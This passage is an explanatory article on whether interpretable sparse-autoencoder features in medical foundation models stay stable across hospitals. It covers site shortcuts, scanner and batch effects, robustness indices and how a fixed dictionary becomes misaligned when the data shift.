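# Do the interpretable features inside medical AI models stay stable from one hospital to another?

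## What a feature dictionary is and what it would mean for one to stay stable

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to break down the internal activity of a larger one. When applied to a medical AI model, it produces a feature dictionary, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of patterns, each active for only some patients. Doctors can recognise and name many of these patterns, such as "plasma cells", "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen) or "tissue fold". Researchers use the dictionaries to search for early signs of disease and to check what a diagnostic model relies on.

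A dictionary comes from particular data, often from a single site, meaning a hospital or study cohort and its patients, scanners, procedures and recording habits. Another site may differ in all of these. *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a chest X-ray model, left open whether its features would hold up across institutions and patient populations. Other researchers have since begun to test this directly.

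### From a scan to a list of numbers

The larger model is usually a foundation model, a network that its developers train once on broad, mostly unlabelled data and that others reuse for many tasks. Training often doesn't need hand-written answers. In *Glyph*, for example, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) hid a random share of each patient's laboratory values and trained a network to fill them in. To do that well, the network has to represent some summary of the patient in its inner layers. That summary, a list of numbers, is the embedding.

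These models compress their inputs heavily. The CT model in Glyph turns an abdominal scan of about eight million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) into 2,048 numbers. A text model turns the findings section of a radiology report into 4,096 numbers, and the laboratory model turns a year of test results into 768. Pathology slides are very large, so *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) uses small patches of tissue, each represented by 1,280 numbers.

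These numbers rarely mean anything individually. Training optimizes the list as a whole, so no single number has to represent a particular concept, such as the liver. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found one reason concepts get mixed together in very small networks. When each concept appears only rarely, a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, though the concepts then interfere with each other somewhat.

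*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. The same directions could represent three findings on a scan, with fluid at (1, 0), calcification at (−0.5, 0.87) and gas at (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is nonzero for all three findings, and a value of −0.5 could mean either calcification or gas, so the second number is also needed to tell them apart.

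Mixed dimensions don't prove that a model holds more concepts than it has dimensions. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the directions for its concepts could all be at right angles to one another, and each dimension would still mix several concepts if those directions didn't line up with the axes.

### The sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers look for the directions themselves. Call the embedding $x$. Holland and colleagues first rescale each of its numbers by the mean and standard deviation at the original hospital. The encoder then gives every entry in the dictionary a score:

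$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ highest and drops the rest, which leaves a list of activations $h = \text{TopK}(z)$. The decoder rebuilds the embedding from what is left:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots + h_n d_n$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $h_i$ is how strongly the feature is active on this input. The dictionary is the list of directions $d_1$ to $d_n$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the original embedding $x$ and the rebuilt embedding $\hat{x}$.

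The older alternative to TopK sets only the negative scores to zero and charges a price for activity, the L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of all activations:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used this version in *EXPOSE* to spread 768-number embeddings of prostate tissue over 3,840 features. Kim and colleagues allowed at most 30 active features per patch, and Holland and colleagues allowed 40 out of 8,192.

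The three findings above can serve as a complete dictionary. In this example, the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, both offsets are zero, and a scan has the embedding (2, 0.3). The dot product of the embedding with each direction gives scores of 2 for fluid, −0.74 for calcification and −1.26 for gas. With $K=1$, the encoder keeps only fluid, at strength 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.1$, the same activations give a total loss of 0.09 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. Lowering the fluid activation to 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.2875, so the penalty makes activations slightly smaller than the values that fit best.

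Suppose a scan shows fluid and gas together, each at strength 1. Its embedding is the sum of the two directions, (0.5, −0.87). This simple encoder scores fluid and gas at 0.5 each, half their true strength, because the overlapping directions interfere with each other. This interference does the least harm where findings rarely occur together.

These dictionaries are nominally larger than the embeddings they describe, but Glyph's yielded fewer features than the embeddings have dimensions: 343 for 2,048 in the CT dictionary, 3,315 for 4,096 in the report dictionary, and 627 for 768 in the laboratory dictionary. Glyph's gain therefore seems to come from better-chosen directions rather than more of them, although a limit of 40 active entries may also have kept out rarer concepts.

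People or a language model label a feature by comparing inputs that strongly activate it with inputs that don't activate it, and writing a short description of the difference. A predictor can then use the feature activations as its inputs. For instance, Witte and colleagues forecast relapse within five years of prostate surgery from a weighted sum of SAE features.

### What a feature audit does

A feature audit examines a model by looking at which features are active and which drive its output. Kim and colleagues audited a detector of breast-cancer metastases in lymph nodes. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the detector's output, then switched features off, starting with the largest contributor, and ran the detector on embeddings rebuilt without them. With the top five features off, the detector classed as normal over 80% of the images it had previously classed as tumour.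 The largest contributor was active on cords and sheets of large cancer cells with enlarged nuclei, a sign that pathologists also use.

That is reassuring about this detector on these slides. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs as tools for auditing models after training and warns that features do not establish that a model's recommendation is correct or safe.

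An audit's result can also depend on which patients it includes. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that if a model relies on a patient's sex, methods that score concepts one at a time will wrongly indicate that it also relies on income or body mass index wherever these are correlated with sex. These correlations may differ at another hospital, so the same model could get a different result there.

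### Six questions inside the word "stable"

Whether an audit's conclusions carry over to another hospital depends on whether the dictionary is stable there. "Stable" can mean at least six things. Five of them concern a fixed dictionary, which researchers train at one site and apply at another without retraining.

*Reconstruction* is how well the dictionary still rebuilds the embeddings. It is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that the rebuilt versions account for, where 1 is a perfect score. A low R² is a clear warning, but a high one proves little. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on an image model whose weights were left random. SAEs rebuilt its embeddings with an R² of up to 0.915, against 0.941 for the trained version. Yet the random model's features were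 of little use for recognising anatomy, scoring between 0.61 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The trained model's full embeddings scored 0.91.

*Activation* is stable if the feature fires as often and as strongly as before. A change isn't necessarily a fault, since an ascites feature should fire more at a hospital with many liver patients.

*Meaning*: does the label still fit the inputs on which the feature fires?

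A feature's *association* is stable if the feature still goes with the same outcome. Holland and colleagues express the association as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a later diagnosis change when the feature's activation rises by one standard deviation. Finding the same association in other patients is called replication.

*Effect* is whether the feature still drives the model's output in the same way. Unlike association, which concerns patients, effect concerns the model. A model can rely heavily on a shortcut, a feature that predicted the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. In a predictor like the one Witte and colleagues built, the weights do not change between hospitals, so one more unit of a feature shifts the log-odds of relapse by the same amount everywhere, and only the number of units can vary. In a predictor with several layers, that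 shift can be larger or smaller depending on what else is active.

*Recovery* means that a new dictionary, trained from scratch on another site's data or on the same data with a new random start, also contains the feature.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Holland and colleagues built their dictionaries at Stanford's main hospital and applied them unchanged to held-out Stanford patients, a community hospital and four Mayo Clinic hospitals in another part of the country. One report feature, R64, is labeled "metastatic disease". The label held at every site, since a language model given only the label could tell reports on which the feature fired from those on which it did not. At Stanford, R64 was associated with 32 later diagnoses, including wasting and septic shock. Of these associations, 25 replicated in the held-out Stanford patients, 26 at the community hospital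 and none at the Mayo Clinic.

The same odds ratios do not show whether activation is stable, because Holland and colleagues first rescale each feature by its own mean and spread at each site. If a feature activated half as strongly throughout a hospital, its odds ratio would not change. The odds ratios also do not measure a feature's effect on a predictor, because they relate the feature directly to diagnoses.

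### How one hospital's data differ from another's

Holland and colleagues suspect that the Mayo Clinic assigns diagnosis codes differently. That would be a distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to build a model or dictionary and the data it is now applied to. Statisticians write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the outcome, and classify shifts by which probabilities change.

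The patient mix can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs $P(X)$ differ, for example because the patients are older, while the chance of disease given the input, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. In a label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so $P(Y)$ changes, but it looks the same in those who have it, so $P(X|Y)$ does not. The differences can be very large. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a set from the company iCAD. A feature that responded perfectly to malignancy would fire on about a quarter of the Emory cases and nearly every iCAD case.

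Measurement can change while the patients stay the same. In an unusually clean example from Witte and colleagues, 8,141 prostate tissue samples each have a matched pair of images from two acquisition set-ups. Because the tissue and outcome are identical, any difference between the two sets of embeddings comes from how the laboratory produced the images.

In medical records, measurement includes the decision to order a test. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* traced shifts at one hospital to changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests (blood tests for heart failure and clotting) it ran. At two other hospitals, the monitoring detected no shift from an upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, so the size of a technical change evidently doesn't predict its consequences well.

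Finally, the relation between findings and outcome, $P(Y|X)$, can change. This is called concept shift, and the standard example is a new treatment that alters the course of a disease. Different coding habits can also cause it, even if the disease itself doesn't change. If one hospital records septic shock under a code that another seldom uses, the same CT report will predict different codes at the two hospitals.

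Real shifts are seldom of only one kind, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a remedy for one kind may fail when several occur together. For example, if a laboratory adopts a method that reads 10% higher, the distribution of its results changes, which is a change in $P(X)$. A given value also indicates a milder abnormality than before, which is a change in $P(Y|X)$.

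## How differences between hospitals reach a model's predictions and embeddings

Some models lose much of their accuracy at a new hospital. A well-known example is a sepsis alarm from Epic, a company whose records software many American hospitals use. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but it was 0.63 in Michigan. At the threshold they examined, the alarm went off in 18% of stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

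Most losses are smaller. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 image-reading algorithms tested on outside data. Seventy did at least slightly worse on that data, including 21 that lost 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 16 did as well or better.

### A network that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays to study how such losses come about. The images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The researchers trained networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images or on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

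| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one hospital did clearly worse at the other. The Indiana results are less certain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

When Zech and colleagues pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai test images, the network trained on both hospitals' data had an AUC of 0.931, far higher than at either hospital alone. A pooled AUC also compares patients from different hospitals, and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pooled images with pneumonia, while the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient should therefore give an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86.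 Zech and colleagues tried this rule, which ignores the content of the X-ray, and got an AUC of 0.861.

To use this rule, a network has to identify where an image comes from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The clues it used included the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray.

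They then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When it was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the network's score on new images from the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

The network did no worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, than at either training hospital taken separately. The original score of 0.931 was too high because it included gains from telling the two hospitals apart, and losing those gains explains much of the drop.

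### Patients, equipment and records

Differences in patient mix can make a model less useful even if its AUC stays the same. Suppose a test detects 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly rules it out in 80% of other patients. About two thirds of its positive results would be right at Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia, but only about one in twenty at the NIH's much lower rate.

Patient mix can also change the AUC, because pneumonia may be harder for a network to distinguish from another lung problem than from a healthy chest. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, largely on inpatient wards, and 16.9% showed oedema (excess fluid in the lungs), compared with 2.1% at the NIH.

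Researchers can separate the effects of scanners from differences between patients by scanning the same tissue on several machines. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues did this in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), digitising 323 tissue specimens on six commercial scanners. The scanners' optics affect sharpness, their light sources affect contrast, and each manufacturer's software processes and compresses the image differently. These differences alter the pixels, which changes the embedding and any prediction that uses it.

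Carloni and colleagues used embeddings from five foundation models to predict whether a lung tumour had a mutation in the gene EGFR. They measured how much a specimen's score varied across scanners, as a proportion of its average score. On 224 specimens held back for testing, the variation averaged between 32% and 45%, depending on the model.

The scores are log-odds, so a specimen with an average score of 1 has a predicted probability of 73%. Variation of 40% would put typical scores between 0.6 and 1.4, which correspond to probabilities between 65% and 80%. The measure exaggerates disagreement for borderline specimens, because their average score is close to zero and dividing by it produces a large number.

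Differences in magnification can harm a model's performance more than differences in colour. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) recoloured a public set of images to imitate five laboratories with different stains. Their best method distinguished cancer from normal tissue with an AUC of 0.906 on whichever imitation laboratory they had left out of training. But all their methods performed at chance on images taken at a different magnification from 150 patients at other institutions.

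Hua and Zhou attribute this extreme failure mainly to the amount of tissue each image covers. A hospital could anticipate it by comparing its magnification with that of the training images. The failure also shows that a simulated change of stain may reveal little about a real change of hospital.

Record-keeping affects accuracy by changing what counts as a correct answer. In the pneumonia study, curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the radiologists' reports. A proprietary language-processing system labelled the NIH images, and Zech and colleagues trained another system on 405 reports to label those from Mount Sinai. The systems may have treated a phrase like "possible pneumonia" differently, so some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% could come from labelling. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences between hospitals.

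### How shortcuts inflate results

A model can use any of these differences as a shortcut if the difference coincides with the diagnosis in the training data. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured the consequences in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. They trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, such as tumour grade, mutations and survival.

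The experiment had two set-ups. In the usual one, slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and test data. In the stricter one, all of a hospital's slides went into the same portion of the data, so the networks were never tested on a hospital they had trained on. The average AUC was 0.069 lower in the stricter set-up, and 20 of the 56 characteristics that the networks could predict in the usual set-up were no longer detectable.

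The losses were uneven. The score for predicting genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance. Scores for predicting tumour grade and for telling lobular from ductal breast cancer, both of which pathologists judge from the tissue, fell little or not at all. Models evidently rely less on the hospital as a clue when the tissue gives a clear basis for the prediction.

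Howard and colleagues also asked where the hospital's signature comes from. Laboratories can differ in how they preserve tissue, how long they leave each stain on, and how they scan the slides. Networks given the images identified the contributing hospital with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, while a network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623. Preparation and scanning therefore seem to account for much more of the signature than patient mix does. Standardising the colours made the hospital only modestly harder to identify, and average AUCs stayed above 0.85.

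Such shortcuts can harm individual patients as well as reduce overall accuracy. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer set where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained in the usual way wrongly predicted African ancestry there more often than networks trained in the stricter way. However, this test included only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

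### Which hospital an embedding comes from

Howard and colleagues trained their networks for particular predictions. Foundation models learn from images without diagnoses, but they can still encode which hospital an image came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this training rewards a model for representing whatever structure recurs in the images. Such structure includes a laboratory's staining, which recurs on every slide the laboratory makes.

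Even features from a network trained on non-medical pictures can identify the institution a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) tested this on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from such a network identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network with the same structure, trained to classify cancers in TCGA, did so with over 86% accuracy.

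*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tissue patches from five cancer types and five centres. Simple classifiers using the models' embeddings predicted the centre more accurately than the cancer type. Accuracy was 99.3% for centre and 83% for cancer type with Phikon-v2, and 95.7% and 78.6% with Virchow2. Some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer, which would lower the accuracy for cancer type.

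Kömen and colleagues extended this work to 20 foundation models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. Their benchmark, PathoROB, contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data.

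High accuracy at identifying the hospital doesn't prove that a model will make this mistake. An embedding can hold information about both the hospital and the disease, and a predictor might use only the information about the disease. Researchers therefore also ask whether the hospital or the disease more strongly influences how similar embeddings are.

### The robustness index

De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index to answer this. For each patch, they find the 50 other patches with the most similar embeddings. They count how many share its cancer type and how many share its hospital, add up the counts for all patches, and divide:

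$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same diagnosis}}{\text{neighbours from the same hospital}}$$

A value above 1 means that diagnosis has more influence on the neighbourhood than the hospital does. PathoROB uses a newer version that leaves out neighbours sharing both, since they could be close for either reason. It also leaves out neighbours that share neither:

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ counts neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and $OS$ counts neighbours with another diagnosis from the same hospital. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 means that diagnosis has more influence than hospital.

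For example, a tumour patch from hospital A might have ten nearest neighbours, of which five are tumour patches from A, two are tumour patches from hospital B, and three are normal patches from A. Seven neighbours share its diagnosis and eight share its hospital, so the original index is 7/8, or 0.875. The newer index leaves out the five neighbours that share both, which gives 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

Neighbours that share both the diagnosis and the hospital pull the original index towards 1. If 40 of 50 neighbours share both, two share only the diagnosis and eight share only the hospital, the original index is 0.875 and the newer one is 0.2. Both values mean that the hospital has more influence than the diagnosis, but the original index makes the difference look much smaller.

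The index also depends on the number of hospitals. By chance, half of a patch's neighbours should come from its own hospital if there are two hospitals, but only a tenth if there are ten. Witte and colleagues, who mask scanner-related SAE features to make predictions more robust, use a version of the index that corrects for this. With two diagnoses and two hospitals, the tumour patch above would score (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 − (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.2. A negative score means that, after correcting for chance, the neighbours match the patch's hospital more than its diagnosis.

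On the original index, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. De Jong and colleagues also looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong diagnoses. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the patch's own hospital, but among the closest ones for Phikon-v2, more than 95% did.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in Kömen and colleagues' work scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the newer index. These scores can't be compared with de Jong and colleagues' scores, because the two indices measure different proportions.

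### What an average index hides

Grisi and colleagues found that the newer index can depend on a small part of the data. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides with and without breast cancer, most of a patch's closest neighbours share both its diagnosis and its hospital. The first neighbour that counts towards the index typically ranks about 149th, but the index used only the nearest 11. As a result, between 10% and 46% of the patches contributed, depending on the model, and each model's score was based on a different set of patches.

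Their alternative gives every patch a score. It searches outwards until it finds the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind, and compares their average distances:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

Suppose the matching diagnoses from other hospitals lie at an average distance of 0.3, and the other diagnoses from the same hospital lie at 0.2. The margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.3) = −0.2, so the hospital dominates around that patch. These are some of the Camelyon results:

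| Model | Accuracy in identifying the hospital | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| H-optimus-0 | 96.5% | 0.659 | 0.05 | 31.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 99.0% | 0.375 | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
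| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on everyday images) | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

The hospital is easy to identify from every model's embeddings, but it shapes some models' embeddings far more than others'. Hibou-L and the much more robust CONCH both separate tumour from normal tissue with accuracies near 97%, so a test of diagnostic accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in robustness.

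Even Virchow2 has a zero or negative margin on about one patch in eight. A hospital whose patients' tissue resembles those patches could have trouble with a model that looks robust on average. Results also vary by dataset. On another PathoROB dataset, of oesophageal tissue, all 20 models had positive median margins, though the hospital still dominated the worst tenth of patches for each model.

The margins help predict how much accuracy a model loses to a shortcut. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which diagnosis and hospital increasingly coincided. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three datasets. The correlations were lower on hospitals absent from training, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because other differences between hospitals also affected accuracy there. The older index predicted shortcut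 losses about as well, so its flaws matter more for finding vulnerable patches than for ranking models.

### Brain scans

Embeddings from brain-scan models also contain information about where the scans were made. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested BrainLM and SwiFT, two models of functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. One of their datasets, ADHD-200, came from nine sites. Using BrainLM's embeddings of this dataset, a simple classifier identified the site with 94.3% accuracy and the diagnosis with 66.7%. With SwiFT's embeddings, its accuracy was 89.5% for site and 71.1% for diagnosis.

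The gap may partly reflect how hard it is to diagnose ADHD from brain activity. Tao and colleagues tested the effect of site more directly by taking healthy people from one site and patients from another. A classifier using SwiFT embeddings separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, and did so again when they swapped the sites. When both sites supplied both groups, accuracy was 60.8%, lower than at either site alone. A study that recruited its patients at one hospital and its healthy volunteers at another could therefore report perfect accuracy even if its classifier had learned nothing about the disease.

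Embeddings can differ even between batches of scans from the same site. The Peking site in ADHD-200 supplied three batches, all made with identical scanners and settings, but the third formed a distinct cluster in the BrainLM embeddings.

In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) studied why models fail on new data, using 4,167 structural brain scans from 17 public datasets. They compared eight representations: four foundation models, three other networks (one of them untrained) and a set of 26 simple image statistics. Each dataset tends to cover one disease and age group, so the datasets differ in more than which hospitals the scans came from.

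All eight representations revealed the source dataset. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the individual datasets, ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, compared with 0.06 for guessing. The untrained network reached 0.94 and the simple statistics 0.92, so the scans themselves contain obvious clues to their source.

Luu and Tuchinov then tried to predict the MRI sequence, the type of scan that determines, for example, whether fluid looks bright or dark. Within a dataset, accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. They then trained a classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy fell to between 0.44 and 0.55 with six of the representations, and to 0.72 and 0.69 with 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, two models trained on many parts of the body.

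The ease of identifying the dataset didn't explain these failures, since 3DINO identified the datasets best and also gave the best predictions on new ones. A uniform shift didn't explain them either, because subtracting each dataset's average embedding brought no significant improvement.

The direction of the change from one sequence to another differed between datasets. Suppose that type-B scans lie one unit to the right of type-A scans in one dataset, but one unit above them in another. A classifier that learned to separate the two types by horizontal position in the first dataset can't tell them apart in the second. Subtracting the averages shifts both groups without rotating them, so the classifier still fails. Across all representations and test datasets, predictions tended to be better when the directions agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

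Matching directions weren't enough for good transfer. BrainIAC, a model trained on brain scans, had fairly consistent directions but transferred poorly. Its differences between sequences were small compared with the variation within each sequence.

In pathology, by contrast, Grisi and colleagues found that models whose embeddings made the hospital easier to identify almost always had lower margins. The difference in methods may partly explain the contrast. Grisi and colleagues identified the hospital from a patch's nearest neighbours, while Luu and Tuchinov trained a classifier that can detect even a faint trace of the dataset. When Luu and Tuchinov looked at nearest neighbours instead, 3DINO stood out as expected. On average, 89% of its neighbours shared the scan's sequence and 87% shared its dataset. For MedicalNet, one of the weaker networks, the figures were 77% and 86%.

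### Does broader training solve the problem?

Hua and Zhou argue that a foundation model trained on slides from many laboratories should already be less sensitive to the differences between them. In support, BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the most robust of the 20 in PathoROB, as were models trained on images together with text reports. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692, from the same work, between the amount of training data and robustness.

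By contrast, *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) describes studies in which models encoded the centre and scanner more prominently than biology, regardless of how much data they were trained on. Both findings can be true, since more data may improve a model's rank without making it robust. Larger models also tend to be newer and to use different training methods, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

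The Camelyon results show that training on pathology slides does not guarantee robustness. DINOv2-B, which learned from everyday images, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse at recognising tumours.

The number of hospitals in the training data does not by itself determine how robust a model is, either. Midnight-12k was trained only on TCGA, which has slides from many institutions. It had the highest median margin in two of Grisi and colleagues' three datasets, although one of those two came from TCGA. Phikon was also trained on TCGA but ranked near the bottom. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its models are the most robust of those it compares, and they were trained on 5.5 million slides from three medical institutions. Aignostics, the company behind Atlas 2, also helped create PathoROB, so an independent comparison would be useful.

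Targeted training may help more than additional data. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training that raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Carloni and colleagues trained an extra layer to make the embeddings of different scans of the same tissue more similar, and the benefit grew as they added scanner types, up to about five. Pairing two similar scanners from one manufacturer helped little. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* reports encouraging robustness in several foundation models applied to sarcoma, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

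The brain MRI results support broad training more strongly, but only for some predictions. 3DINO was trained on about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET scans of many organs, and SAM-Med3D on about 22,000 CT and MRI scans. Both predicted the sequence better than the untrained network on all ten datasets that allowed the comparison. BrainIAC and BrainFM, which specialise in the brain, did not do significantly better than the untrained network.

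Some of 3DINO's advantage came from how it adjusts a scan's brightness before processing it. With another common adjustment, its accuracy on new datasets fell from 0.72 to 0.62. Using 3DINO's type of adjustment with MedicalNet raised MedicalNet's accuracy from 0.44 to 0.60, more than BrainIAC or BrainFM achieved with training on brain scans.

When Luu and Tuchinov predicted a patient's sex instead of the sequence, most of the advantage of broad training disappeared. On new datasets, 3DINO scored 0.65 and SAM-Med3D scored 0.69, while the untrained network scored 0.64 and guessing would score 0.50. Broad training had made the models' representation of a scan's overall contrast more consistent across datasets, but it had helped much less with the anatomical differences between men and women, which are subtler, like many signs of disease.

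## How a change in the data misaligns a fixed dictionary

If directions in the embeddings differ between datasets, as Luu and Tuchinov found for brain scans, a dictionary from one site may be misaligned with the data at another. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a distance that measures this misalignment, proves how it relates to reconstruction, and proposes a quick repair. Its experiments used language models, but the mathematics applies to any embeddings.

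### The faithfulness gap

The account starts from the second-moment matrix, which averages the product of each embedding with its own transpose over all the inputs from a site:

$$M = \mathbb{E}[\,x x^\top]$$

For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top M u$ is the average squared component of the embeddings along $u$, or the "energy" in that direction. The eigenvectors of $M$ are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are their energies. The top $r$ eigenvectors span the active subspace, where most of the energy lies.

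A second-moment shift is any difference in $M$ between two sites. A scanner that moves every embedding by the same amount causes one, and so does a larger share of liver patients.

The dictionary has a main subspace too, spanned by the $r$ perpendicular directions that best summarise its entries. Let $\Pi$ stand for projection onto a subspace, which keeps the part of an embedding inside the subspace and drops the rest. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the dictionary's projection and the one for the new data:

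$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the two subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits how far the active subspace can move when the data change:

$$\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{home}} \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{home}}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{home}} \rVert_F$$

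Here $\gamma$ is the difference between the $r$-th eigenvalue and the next. If $\gamma$ is small, a slight change in the data can swap the order of two directions, so the bound allows the active subspace to move a lot. The bound applies to the dictionary only if the dictionary's main subspace matches the active subspace at the home hospital. Otherwise, the mismatch there adds to the possible gap at the new hospital.

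The other bound concerns the projection loss $L$, the average squared length of whatever a projection drops. Even the best subspace with $r$ dimensions loses something. The excess over that minimum satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

with the eigenvalues taken from the new data. Misalignment therefore always costs something if $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ is above zero, and the most it can cost grows with the square of the gap.

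A case with two dimensions and $r=1$ shows how this works. At the home hospital, the embeddings have an energy of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the dictionary's main direction is horizontal. At the new hospital the energies are the same, but the main axis has turned by 30 degrees:

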